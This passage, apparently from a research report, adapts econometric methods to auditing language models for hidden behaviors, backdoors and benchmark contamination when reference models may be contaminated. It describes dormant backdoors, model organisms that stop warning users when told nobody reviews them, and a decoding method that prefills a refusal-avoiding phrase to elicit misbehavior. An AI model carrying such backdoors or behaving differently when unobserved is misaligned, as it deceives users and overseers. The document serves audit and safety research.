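If the first checkpoint is clean, the behavior must therefore appear somewhere in the series. But if it grows slowly, the change at each step may be too small to detect. An 18-point increase spread evenly over 20 steps is less than 1 point per step, so the auditor should also compare checkpoints that are further apart.

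If the first checkpoint already has the behavior, the series reveals only later changes. Using earlier checkpoints helps up to a point, but the earliest is a network with random weights, which lacks the behavior but can't answer questions.

Forecasts are also unreliable across a change of training stage. In Hu and colleagues' models, the backdoor emerged only when the models learned the chat format. A forecast from earlier checkpoints would have shown almost no misbehavior. An auditor using it would have estimated the total effect correctly but might have wrongly blamed the fine-tuning for the sudden rise.

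#### Checking the reference's history

Economists also assess a control group with a pre-trend check, which tests whether the treated and control groups changed in parallel before the treatment. If they did, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the treatment.

An auditor learns very little from this check. Two siblings are the same model until their training diverges, so they always pass, whatever happens to either one afterward. Models with separate pretraining have no common timeline for comparing their trends.

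O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, forecast each donor's value instead. They use pre-treatment data to learn how a donor's value depends on all donors' values in the previous period. They then predict its value just after the treatment and exclude the donor if the actual value falls outside, for example, an 80 percent prediction interval. Even if the predictions are well calibrated, that interval would exclude about one in five clean donors.

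A donor may miss its forecast because the treatment affected it, or because some other event changed conditions for all the donors at the same time. The method assumes the first explanation, so a common shock leads it to reject clean donors. It can also accept a contaminated donor if the data are noisy and the spillover is small. Averaging over longer periods reduces the noise and helps catch delayed spillovers, but it also allows more unrelated events to affect the results.

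To apply this to models, an auditor would need regular checkpoints for every reference and a date when contamination might have begun. Developers change their training data and methods between stages, so most references would deviate from their forecasts at some point for harmless reasons. The method would also miss a reference that acquired the behavior before the series began. It might be useful for models that a developer updates in small, regular steps, but it is poorly suited to a handful of public releases.

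### Negative controls and placebo fine-tunes

In a negative control, the true effect is zero, so any measured effect reveals a bias. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this idea to a test for whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. The test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to tell the benchmark's questions from similar ones that the model has presumably never seen. The probe may succeed because the model has memorized the benchmark, or because the two sets of questions differ in topic or wording.

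Braun therefore splits the unseen questions into two groups and trains the probe to tell them apart. The model has memorized neither group, so any success must come from differences in the text, and Braun subtracts this success from the main result. In one simulation, where the text differences became easier to detect in the model's later layers, the correction reduced the rate at which the test wrongly reported memorization from 72 percent to 5 percent.

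The correction was less reliable on real models. When Braun repeated it with different random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test allowed for. Including this extra variation raised the p-value of the only statistically significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Braun now requires at least eight splits to measure how much the correction varies.

An audit of hidden behavior can use two kinds of negative control. One is a set of prompts on which the behavior should not appear. If the suspect and the reference differ on these prompts, the cause may be formatting, the server or general style. The other is a placebo model, fine-tuned from the same base as the suspect on harmless data of a similar size and style. Comparing the placebo model with the base shows how ordinary fine-tuning affects the measurement.

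A matched control can serve as a placebo like those that exposed false detections in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues. Braun's results suggest that one placebo is not enough, because retraining on the same data could give a noticeably different baseline. The auditor should train several controls and account for the variation between them when judging the suspect model.

Negative controls mainly protect against false alarms. They usually do not reveal a behavior inherited from the base model, because the placebo inherits it too. Comparing the placebo with the base model would then show no difference, the result the auditor hoped for.

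The exception is a behavior that is dormant in the base model, like the backdoor from Hu and colleagues. If a placebo trained on data known to be clean starts to misbehave, the base model is the likely source. But the auditor would see this only with prompts that trigger the behavior.

Braun also shows why economists and safety auditors may worry about different errors. One of Braun's measures uses a second model to estimate how much the text of the two sets of questions differs. If that model had trained on the benchmark, the estimate would be too high and the evidence of memorization in the suspect model would be weaker. Braun prefers this error because it makes a false accusation less likely, but in a safety audit it could let a dangerous model pass.

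### Triple differences

A triple difference repeats a difference-in-differences calculation for a group the policy was not meant to affect, then subtracts the second result from the first. For example, if a region offers tax credits to exporting firms, an economist can compare exporters with other firms in that region, then subtract the same comparison in a region without the credits. This removes both region-wide trends and trends that affect exporters everywhere.

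De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, show what happens if the policy also affects the other firms in the region. If trends would otherwise meet the method's requirements and the treated firms do not affect one another, then

triple difference = effect on treated firms − spillover on untreated firms

One study examined a program that began offering credits to some firms in the Italian region of Campania in 2018, with part of Sicily as the comparison. Employment rose by about 6.8 percent at the firms that could receive the credits and by 3.8 percent at firms in other industries that probably benefited indirectly. The standard triple difference understated the program's effect because it subtracted part of this indirect benefit.

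An auditor could take the three differences between the suspect and a reference, between before and after fine-tuning, and between two sets of prompts. Suppose fine-tuning adds 18 points to the suspect's rate of recommending a bank when users ask about savings. It also makes the suspect name more companies in general, which adds 3 points on every subject. The auditor uses prompts about mortgages as the control. The table shows the triple difference when the behavior spreads to mortgages, adding 6 points there, and when the reference also learns the behavior.

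| Situation | Suspect's change minus reference's, savings | Suspect's change minus reference's, mortgages | Triple difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior stays within savings | 21 − 0 = 21 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 18 |
| Behavior also spreads to mortgages | 21 − 0 = 21 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 12 |
| Same, and the reference gains 13 points on savings | 21 − 13 = 8 | 9 − 0 = 9 | −1 |
| Same, but the reference gains 13 points on both | 21 − 13 = 8 | 9 − 13 = −4 | 12 |

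In the first row, the third difference correctly removes the 3 points unrelated to the hidden behavior. In the second row, it also removes 6 points that are due to the hidden behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues' tests suggest that such spread may be common, at least in a model's activations.

In the last two rows, the reference model is contaminated. If it gained the behavior equally on both sets of prompts, the contamination cancels out of the estimate. If it gained the behavior only on the savings prompts, the estimate is −1 point, and the auditor might conclude that the fine-tuning had done nothing.

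De Nicolò and colleagues correct for spillovers within the treated region by finding a third group there that the policy neither targets nor plausibly affects. As that group, an auditor could use prompts about cooking, where the suspect's rate rises by only the general 3 points. With a clean reference, this restores the correct estimate of 18. But the method assumes that the comparison region is unaffected. With the reference that gained 13 points on savings, the estimate is 21 − 13 − 3 = 5, the same as in the original comparison between the suspect and its contaminated sibling.

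Clean prompts are easier to find than clean models, since an auditor can write questions on any subject. But an auditor who doesn't know the behavior can't be sure which subjects it affects, so triple differences are best for measuring a suspected behavior after another method has found it.

### Which diagnostics transfer

The table groups the diagnostics by what they require of the reference models. Negative controls can be applied to reference models because they can measure ordinary variation even when no reference is clean, although they rarely detect contamination.

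| Transfers? | Diagnostic | Sign of contamination | When it gives no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Checkpoint series | The suspect changed more from its own forecast than it differs from the reference | The behavior predates the first checkpoint |
| Yes | Negative controls and placebo fine-tunes | A placebo develops the behavior from clean data | The base already shows the behavior, or the prompts never bring it out |
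| Only if one reference is clean | Distance test | The estimate grows with more distant references | All references are equally contaminated |
| Only if one reference is clean | Donor exclusion and leave-one-out estimates | Leaving out one reference changes the estimate sharply | All references are equally contaminated |
| Only if one reference is clean | Second control group | Two references with different exposure give different estimates | Both learned the behavior from the same source |
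| Only if one reference is clean | Triple difference | The result changes when the auditor switches references | All references changed in the same way |
| No | Pre-trend check | None that an auditor can rely on | Siblings always pass, and unrelated models have no common timeline |
| No, except for regularly updated models | Forecasting each reference | A reference misses its forecast | The reference had the behavior before the series began |

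## Bounding the bias from a contaminated reference

None of these diagnostics can prove that a reference is clean, but an auditor can work out how much contamination would change the audit's conclusion and then consider whether that much is plausible.

### The simplest bound

Suppose a company wants to know how much its fine-tuning raised the suspect's rate of some behavior, and the only reference is a sibling that may be contaminated. Let g be the amount by which contamination raised the sibling's rate. Without it, the sibling's rate would have been p_R − g. If that is also the rate the suspect would have had without its fine-tuning, the effect of the fine-tuning is

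p_S − (p_R − g) = D + g

The company doesn't know g, but if it can assume that g lies between 0 and some limit G, the effect lies between D and D + G. D is estimated from a limited number of prompts, so it has a confidence interval. If that interval runs from L to U, the interval for the effect runs from L to U + G.

Suppose the upper confidence limit U is 0.05 and the company considers an effect of 0.10 or more serious. The company can rule out a serious effect only if 0.05 + G is less than 0.10, so G must be below 0.05. Five percentage points is the audit's breakdown value, the smallest amount of contamination that would overturn its conclusion. An auditor can report this value without knowing G and let readers judge whether the sibling could be that contaminated.

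Testing more prompts raises the breakdown value, but never above the difference between 0.10 and D. If D is 0.01 with a margin of error of 0.04, testing sixteen times as many prompts would cut the margin to 0.01 and raise the breakdown value to 0.08, where the limit is 0.09.

This kind of contamination can invalidate only a favorable conclusion. If L is above zero, the effect is positive whatever the value of G, so a contaminated reference cannot explain why the suspect shows more of the behavior. But the sibling's training may instead have reduced the behavior, as when its developer trained out the habit of recommending a bank. If that training could have lowered the sibling's rate by up to H, the interval for the effect starts at L − H.

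When the auditor can count the behavior, G can be at most p_R, the reference's rate, because contamination can't have added more than the whole of that rate. Setting G equal to p_R gives an upper limit of D + p_R, which equals p_S, the suspect's own rate. An assumption about G is therefore useful only if it limits G to less than p_R. Logits and activations have no natural zero, so for them the limit on G has to come from outside the comparison.

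### A pool with a few contaminated references

With many reference models, it may be easier to put an upper limit on how many are contaminated than on how strongly they are contaminated. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that an analyst who has an upper limit, λ, on the share of bad data can often bound an average.

Suppose a pool of references shows the behavior in 12 percent of its answers, and at most 10 percent of the references are contaminated. Each reference answered the same number of prompts. The clean rate is lowest if the contaminated references show the behavior in every answer, and highest if they never show it. Writing q for the pool's rate, the two limits are

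(q − λ) / (1 − λ) and q / (1 − λ)

Here the bounds are 0.02/0.90 = 0.022 and 0.12/0.90 = 0.133. If the suspect's rate is 0.15, the effect lies between 0.017 and 0.128. The table shows how quickly the range widens as λ grows.

| Largest share contaminated (λ) | Clean rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 3 points |
| 5% | 7.4 to 12.6% | 2.4 to 7.6 points |
| 10% | 2.2 to 13.3% | 1.7 to 12.8 points |
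| 20% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15 points |
| 50% | 0 to 24% | −9 to 15 points |

An auditor can rule out an effect of 10 points only if λ is below about 7.4 percent. That is the breakdown value for this pool, and it ignores sampling error, which would lower it.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If contaminated references show the behavior at least as often as clean ones, the clean rate is at most 12 percent, so the effect is at least 3 points. If contaminated references also show it in at most half their answers, the clean rate is at least (0.12 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.078, so the effect is at most 7.2 points.

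The auditor can also look at each reference's rate separately. Suppose nine of ten references have a rate of 6 percent and the tenth has a rate of 66 percent, so the average is again 12 percent. If one of the ten is contaminated, the average of the clean references is 6 percent if the tenth is the contaminated one and 12.7 percent if any other is. The effect is then between 2.3 and 9 percentage points.

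The median is even safer. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), an earlier version of the paper, gives a formula that puts the clean median between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the pool when λ = 10 percent. In this example, both percentiles are 6 percent. But the median describes a typical reference, so it would not reflect a behavior that a minority of clean models have for harmless reasons.

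All of these bounds assume that contamination is unrelated to how a reference would otherwise behave. That may be false. For example, developers who train on another model's outputs might also make different choices about refusals or style. Without the assumption, the average clean rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from q − λ to q + λ, which is 2 to 22 percent in the original example. The effect could then be anywhere from −7 to 13 points.

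Horowitz and Manski applied both versions to US household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for at most 12.1 percent of households, and it reported that 51.5 percent of all households had incomes below $30,000. If the missing answers could have been anything, the true share was between 39.4 and 63.6 percent. Among the households that did answer, it was between 44.8 and 58.6 percent. The Census Bureau could calculate λ because it knew how many answers it had filled in, but an auditor has no such count.

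Horowitz and Manski argue that methods that tolerate some bad data don't avoid the problem, because they also rely on a limit on the share of bad data, even if nobody states it. An auditor who takes the median of several references is assuming that fewer than half are contaminated. For siblings, a limit like 10 percent may not make sense. If the behavior came from their shared base, they probably all have it, and when λ is 100 percent the pool provides no information about the clean rate.

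### Limits based on past differences

In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) assume limits on how much outcomes can vary between places and over time, rather than strictly parallel trends. They use these bounded-variation assumptions to study the effect of gun laws on crime in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois.

An auditor could make similar assumptions about models. Suppose a developer puts a suspect model and a reference model through the same training stage. The suspect's rate of a behavior rises from 2 to 20 percent, and the reference's from 1 to 8 percent. The developer wants to know how much of the suspect's final rate came from one dataset that only the suspect was meant to receive. The table shows what the developer could conclude under each of three assumptions, each with a limit of 3 percentage points.

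| Assumption about the suspect without that dataset | Its possible rate | Effect of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate would have stayed within 3 points of its earlier 2% | 0 to 5% | 15 to 20 points |
| Its rate would have ended within 3 points of the reference's 8% | 5 to 11% | 9 to 15 points |
| Its rise would have been within 3 points of the reference's 7-point rise | 6 to 12% | 8 to 14 points |

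The ranges in the top and bottom rows don't overlap, so at least one of those assumptions is false. The rest of the training stage may raise the behavior in any model. Alternatively, some of the dataset may have reached the reference model, in which case the top row is the better guide.

The choice of 3 points is arbitrary, and Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, base the limit on past data instead. Any difference between the changes in the treated and control groups before the treatment must have some other cause. They assume that the difference due to other causes after the treatment is no more than M̄ times the largest one seen before it. Manski and Pepper had already used past differences to set their limits, and Rambachan and Roth added confidence intervals that allow for the often large errors in measuring those differences.

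The guide to *HonestDiD*, the software for this method, gives the example of US states that in 2014 expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The outcome is the share of low-income childless adults who had insurance.

| M̄ | 95% interval for the effect in 2014 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 6.7 points |
| 1 | 1.7 to 7.2 points |
| 1.5 | 0.9 to 8.0 points |
| 2 | −0.1 to 8.8 points |

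The finding that the expansion increased coverage holds until M̄ is close to 2. To dismiss it, a critic would have to argue that something other than the expansion made coverage in the states diverge in 2014 by about twice as much as in any earlier year.

The same argument is much weaker for models. Siblings have no differences before their training diverges, so a bound set as a multiple of past differences would be zero, and the method would give a narrow interval however contaminated the sibling later became. Past differences are also a poor guide when a backdoor lies dormant, as it did in Hu and colleagues' models before chat training. Bounds of this kind are better suited to gradual drift, such as a model becoming slightly more flattering with each update.

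### Outside information that gives a single answer

With enough outside information, an analyst can replace a range with a single estimate. The D/(1 − c) correction does this, but requires knowing how strongly the control group was treated. Imbens and Lancaster (1993; journal version 1996) studied another example in *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls*, where a researcher has one sample of people known to be unemployed and a second sample of the general population. Some people in the second sample are also unemployed, but the researcher doesn't know which.

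The two samples still reveal relative risks. If 40 percent of the unemployed sample is under 25, compared with 20 percent of the general population, then young people are twice as likely as the average person to be unemployed. In general, let P(x) be the chance that someone with characteristic x is unemployed, and let q now be the overall unemployment rate. Then

P(x) / q = (share of the unemployed with x) / (share of the population with x)

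The samples alone don't reveal P(x), but researchers can calculate it if they also have a published unemployment rate, q. If q is 5 percent, the rate among young people is 10 percent. They can sometimes do without q by assuming a mathematical form for P(x), but the answer then depends on that form being right.

For an auditor, the cases would be models known to have the hidden behavior, and the population would be all public models. Suppose 60 percent of the known cases were trained on one company's preference data, compared with 15 percent of public models. If 5 percent of public models have the behavior, then 20 percent of those trained on that data have it, compared with about 2.4 percent of the rest. The auditor could choose references from models not trained on that data and estimate that 2.4 percent of them are contaminated.

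However, nobody publishes a rate for hidden behaviors comparable to the unemployment rate. The known cases would also have to be typical of all cases, and they probably overrepresent backdoors that are easy to find. A calculation like this could help an auditor choose between references, but its absolute numbers would be little more than guesses.

### Where the limits could come from

The most direct way to bound G is to test the reference. If none of 300 independent answers shows the behavior, its true rate on prompts like those tested is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so G is below 0.01. An auditor can trust this bound for a behavior they can name and elicit, but it does not cover a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the prompts.

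An auditor who can't name the behavior can still search each reference and discard any that look suspicious. In *AuditBench*, the best tool led an agent to the hidden behavior in 58 percent of runs. Suppose 30 percent of the available references are contaminated, and the auditor keeps only those in which such an agent finds nothing. The contaminated share of the remaining references would be

(0.30 × 0.42) / (0.30 × 0.42 + 0.70) ≈ 0.15

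The search would therefore halve λ from 30 to 15 percent, which is still too high to rule out a 10-point effect in the earlier example. The calculation also assumes that the agent raises no false alarms and that real hidden behaviors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably optimistic. An auditor would still need evidence for the starting figure of 30 percent.

An auditor could also estimate λ from training records. If 2 of 20 references trained on a suspicious dataset, the auditor might set λ at 10 percent. This could be too high, because exposure doesn't always produce the behavior, or too low, because records omit whatever developers didn't know or didn't disclose. Setting λ too low is more dangerous because it makes the bound too narrow. Release dates are more reliable, but Xiao and Cheng found that they often rule out every available model.

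A developer can also measure the effect of a suspected source by training a copy of a clean model on the suspicious data, or on an imitation of it, and recording how much the rate of the behavior rises. This measures G, but only for one source and one model. How well the result applies to the real reference depends on how much the effect of the same data varies between models, which researchers who study leaked benchmark questions have measured.

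### CleanScore

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) built an audit around an explicit limit on an unknown bias. The audit tests whether a model scores higher on a benchmark because it was trained on the questions. It compares the model's scores on the published questions with its scores on rewritten versions, so the published wording takes the place of the suspect model and the rewrites take the place of the reference model.

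For each question, the auditor needs two rewrites with the same facts and the same answer. The auditor subtracts the model's average accuracy on the rewrites from its accuracy on the published wording. Averaged over all the questions, this gives the public-form advantage, Δ. A rewrite may be slightly harder or easier than the original for any model, so the advantage has two parts:

Δ = τ + b

Here τ is the part due to having seen the published question, and b is the difference that rewriting would have made anyway.

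To estimate b, Opoku and Banahene wrote a control bank of unpublished questions, each with a first version and two rewrites. No model can have seen them, so the difference in accuracy between first versions and rewrites, b_C, comes from the rewriting alone. The control questions may not behave exactly like the benchmark's, so the auditor assumes that b is within a distance ρ of b_C, and calls ρ the transport radius.

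If the confidence interval for Δ runs from L_Δ to U_Δ, and the one for b_C runs from L_C to U_C, then τ lies in the sensitivity interval

[L_Δ − U_C − ρ, U_Δ − L_C + ρ]

The radius has the same role as G. Opoku and Banahene can't determine it from the data, so they report results for several values from 0 to 0.10, with 0.02 as the main one.

The experiment tested five models on 200 math problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the advantage (Δ) was 1.8 points and the control gap was 0.8 points. The best estimate of τ is therefore 1 point, but the sensitivity interval runs from about −11 to +13. Of the roughly 12 points on either side, about 4 come from uncertainty in Δ, nearly 6 from uncertainty in the control gap, and 2 from the radius. The control gap contributes the most because the control bank has only 60 math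 questions.

None of the ten model-benchmark combinations met the paper's standard for an advantage, which requires both Δ and τ to be clearly different from zero. But the standard is so strict that it would usually miss a real advantage. In simulations, it detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5 percent of GSM8K audits and 11 percent of ARC audits, while testing Δ alone detected it in at least 96 percent. With 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions, the full standard would detect it in 58 percent of GSM8K audits and 87 percent of ARC audits.

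Opoku and Banahene also simulated what happens if the radius is too small. When the control bank differed from the benchmark by 5 points and the radius was zero, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value only 44.5 percent of the time. Coverage rose to 93.1 percent with a radius of 0.025 and to 99.97 percent with the correct radius of 0.05, which made the interval twice as wide as with a radius of zero.

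The control bank has no direct equivalent in a comparison between models. Opoku and Banahene know their questions are clean because they created them. The nearest equivalent is a set of harmless prompts, but this negative control would not show whether the reference shares the hidden behavior.

### A leak that the comparison mostly missed

CleanScore assumes that seeing a published question does not also help a model answer the rewrites. Opoku and Banahene tested this by leaking questions on purpose. They fine-tuned each of four small models on 1,000 examples that included the published wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions, and kept the other 100 as a control. They repeated the training four times for each model and measured how much more accuracy rose on the leaked questions than on the control questions.

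| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on rewrites | Difference an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.5 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 points | 36.1 points | 9.9 points |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 points | 21.3 points | −3.3 points |
| Average | 25.2 points | 19.2 points | 6.0 points |

The models' accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on the rewrites, which they had never seen. An auditor comparing the two would therefore have missed an estimated 76 percent of the leak's effect. The 95 percent interval for this share is 50 to 113 percent, where a value above 100 means that accuracy rose more on the rewrites than on the leaked wording. This was the average result for StableLM, so an auditor would have seen a small difference in the wrong direction.

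The rewrites are a contaminated reference, so the correction D/(1 − c) applies, where D is the visible difference and c is the share of the effect that the reference also has. With D at 6 points and c at 0.76, the full effect is 25 points, but if c were 0.5, it would be only 12. Repeating the training did not narrow the interval for c, because every run used the same questions.

The results also show that a limit based on planted behavior in one model may not hold for another. The same leak raised accuracy by 12.5 points in one model and 46 in another, so a G measured on one model could be almost four times too small for another. Some of that variation has little to do with learning the answers. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the questions that were not leaked, so much of its apparent gain came from forgetting the leaked ones less.

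Planting can also fail. When Opoku and Banahene first leaked ARC questions to StableLM, they ended each example with the letter of the correct option, and accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points. Their test showed the model no letters and ranked the options by the probability the model assigned to each option's text, while the training had mostly taught the model to favor whichever option came first. If they had not checked that the leak worked, they might have concluded that leaked questions do no harm.

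Opoku and Banahene tried again with the text of the correct answer in place of the letter. The model gained 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 on the rewrites, so an audit would have found almost no difference. This happened because the ARC rewrites changed the question but kept the options word for word, and the model had memorized the correct option. When they also reworded the options, the gain on the rewrites fell to about 20 points. Comparing the published questions with these deeper rewrites would have revealed a difference of about 28 points. The rewrite had to change the text the model had memorized in order to expose the leak. Similarly, to expose a hidden behavior, a reference model has to lack whatever gave the suspect model that behavior.

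### Paired training runs

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, asked how many questions an auditor needs to detect that a model has seen part of a benchmark. The answer depends on the share of questions it has seen, α, and on how differently it responds to those questions. They measure the difference with a score, such as how surprising the model finds the text. The score's efficacy, e, is the gap between its averages on seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. For a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, the number of questions is roughly

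m = (2.49 / (α e))²

If e is 1 and the model has seen 10 percent of the benchmark (α = 0.1), the auditor needs about 620 questions. Halving either α or e raises this to about 2,500. If having seen a question doesn't affect the score, e is zero and no number of questions is enough.

In practice, the formula is too optimistic. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine settings where they knew which texts the model had seen. With the number of texts it recommended, the chance of detection was between 1 and 74 percent, not the intended 80. Simulating the actual test worked better. In eight of the settings, the numbers it recommended gave a 79 to 92 percent chance of detection, and in the ninth it correctly gave no recommendation.

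They also derived a guaranteed lower limit on α, but at the sizes they tested it was always zero. To certify that a model had seen 10 to 20 percent of a benchmark, an auditor would need groups of about 3,500 to 79,000 items.

All of this requires knowing how the model responds to questions it has not seen. Shihab and colleagues point out that if an auditor can say nothing about what clean behavior looks like, any observed behavior could count as clean. To get a clean comparison, they trained models in pairs. Both models in each pair started from the same small model, Pythia-160M, and continued training on the same background text in the same order. Only one also trained on four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They measured the gap between those 200 questions and 200 others in each model, then subtracted the clean model's gap from the exposed model's.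 They did this with five pairs for each of four kinds of exposure.

| What the exposed model trained on | Average difference between paired models |
|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 |
| The same text with the words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answers only | −0.01 |

In the last row, the clean model, which had not trained on the answers, showed the same gap of 0.19, so training on the answers did not cause it. Without the clean run, the gap would have looked like an effect of that training. The other three rows show real effects of training on the answers, but their sizes are not strictly comparable because the researchers accepted paraphrases for only 138 of the 200 questions.

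A developer could use the same design to measure G for a hidden behavior by training pairs of reference models with and without a suspicious dataset. The difference within each pair would show how much the dataset raises the rate of the behavior, but would not include anything that both models inherited from their starting point. Shihab and colleagues face the same limitation, since Pythia might already have been trained on SQuAD, and they claim only to measure the effect of further exposure.

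The developer would also have to allow for variation between runs. Suppose the dataset raises the reference's rate by 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 points in five pairs, and the audit's breakdown value is 5 points. The average rise of 4 points is below the breakdown value, but the actual reference comes from a single training run, and the rise in one of the five runs was large enough to overturn the audit's conclusion. The developer should therefore set G at 8 points or higher. Outside auditors usually can't train such pairs.

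## Audits that do not rely on a clean second model

An outside auditor may have no clean reference model, no way to train one, and no convincing limit on how contaminated the available models are. MINT Lab's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues question whether a clean ancestor exists for many behaviors, because a model goes through pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. The auditor can still compare the suspect model with something other than a ready-made second model.

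| Approach | What the auditor compares the suspect with | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | A description of how the model should behave | The prompts bring out the behavior, and the judge recognizes it |
| Same model, different prompt | The suspect's own predictions under other instructions | The instructions change the behavior |
| Same model, other behaviors | How readily the suspect learns unrelated behaviors | Those behaviors are not hidden in it too, and are about as easy to learn |
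| Constructed reference | A copy trained without a suspected source | The suspicion is right, and the starting model is clean |

### A written standard

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports tests of six OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The tests used 596 short conversations covering 225 of the document's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent.

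This calculation involves no subtraction, so a behavior that all six models share still counts against each of them. If they all recommend the same bank and the standard forbids favoritism, they all fail.

However, Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often they come up in real use. They recommend comparing the models' scores on each section of the document. That makes sense for tracking progress, but it uses the other models as references again, and a violation common to all six would not show up as a difference in scores. An auditor looking for shared behavior should read the individual violations.

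The prompts limit what the audit can find. There are fewer than three per clause on average, and a model that breaks a clause in 20 percent of relevant answers has about an even chance of answering three prompts without a violation. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests, which would rarely set off a backdoor. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers also publish results collected after a model's release, when users' requests include situations that testers did not anticipate.

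The judge is itself a second model and may have the same fault as the audited model. If both learned to flatter users from the same data, the judge might not flag flattery as a problem. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) included this overlap by design. It tested whether each company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by the company's own model. Anthropic's model complied in about 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent.

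A judge model only needs to recognize the hidden behavior, so it can be useful even if it has the behavior itself. For example, a model that recommends a bank can still notice a recommendation when it is given a rule against them. The auditor can test a judge by writing answers that break the rule and checking whether the judge catches them. Guo and Wolfe's team did this for every prompt, comparing the judge's grades with human labels. Testing a reference model for a hidden behavior is harder because the auditor may need to know what triggers the behavior.

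Using judges from several companies also helps. Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the scores were similar to those from each company's own judge. This is some evidence against favoritism, but the three judges could still miss the same problems, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

An auditor can calculate how bad the judge would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the judge flags 2 percent of answers, none of them wrongly, and the hospital will accept a true violation rate of up to 5 percent. If the judge catches a share h of violations, the true rate is 2/h percent. The model passes if h is at least 0.4, so the breakdown value is a miss rate of 60 percent. Kaplan's judge caught 77 percent of harmful medical answers, and at that catch rate the true rate would be 2.6 percent.

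The standard can be wrong as well. One clause of OpenAI's document called for models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the models did not try to prevent imminent harm. A standard also doesn't help auditors find a behavior that its writers never thought to rule out, such as preferring recipes with chocolate.

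### The same model under a different prompt

Adversarial decoding, like logit-difference amplification, exaggerates the difference between two models' logits. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that adversarial decoding matches rank-one truncation on *AuditBench*. It also works without the base model if the reference is a model prompted to behave safely, which can be the suspect model itself.

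A model's predictions depend on its input as well as its weights, so two copies of one model can disagree if only one of them has the safety prompt. For a conversation x and a safety prompt s, the difference for token v is

Δ(v) = ℓ_S(v | x) − ℓ_S(v | s, x)

Suppose a hidden behavior adds b to the logit of a bank's name, and a fraction r of that boost remains under the safety prompt. The behavior then contributes (1 − r)b to the difference between the logits without and with the prompt. If b is 3 and r is one third, it contributes 2. Adding the difference to the suspect's own logits raises the total boost from 3 to 5, which makes the name about 148 times as likely as it would be without the behavior, instead of 20 times.

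This reference is contaminated because its weights contain everything the suspect's do. It can still be useful, since the comparison needs only a reference that behaves differently, and instructions can produce that difference even if the hidden behavior came from pretraining. But the fraction r of the behavior that remains under those instructions has the same effect as the degree of sharing between two models, and when r is 1 the behavior cancels completely.

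That could happen if the model doesn't treat the behavior as unsafe. For example, putting chocolate in recipes isn't unsafe, so a safety prompt may not stop it. A backdoor might also override the instructions.

The difference can also disappear because the behavior appears under neither prompt. The model organisms in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, by Kane, Jiao and colleagues, misbehave only when their instructions say that nobody will review their answers. One of them then stops warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers also trained these models to behave well with no instructions or with a standard request to be helpful, harmless and honest, so comparing those two conditions would reveal little, and an auditor would have to think of mentioning oversight to find the behavior.

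The choice of prompt therefore matters a lot. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* describes a way to learn two opposite prompts by optimization, because handwritten prompts limit the contrast. The method is meant to make a model's answers safer, but an auditor could use the same contrast to look for harmful ones.

#### Adding instead of subtracting

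Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, also run one model under two prompts, but they add the results. Their method, LogitTilt, instructs the second copy to show a particular behavior and starts its answer with a phrase that makes refusal less likely. It then samples each token using

log p(v | x) + β log p(v | s, x)

where s now stands for those instructions and the opening phrase, and β sets their influence. The method favors tokens that are likely both for the ordinary model and for the model trying to misbehave. Because nothing cancels, it doesn't matter whether other models have the behavior.

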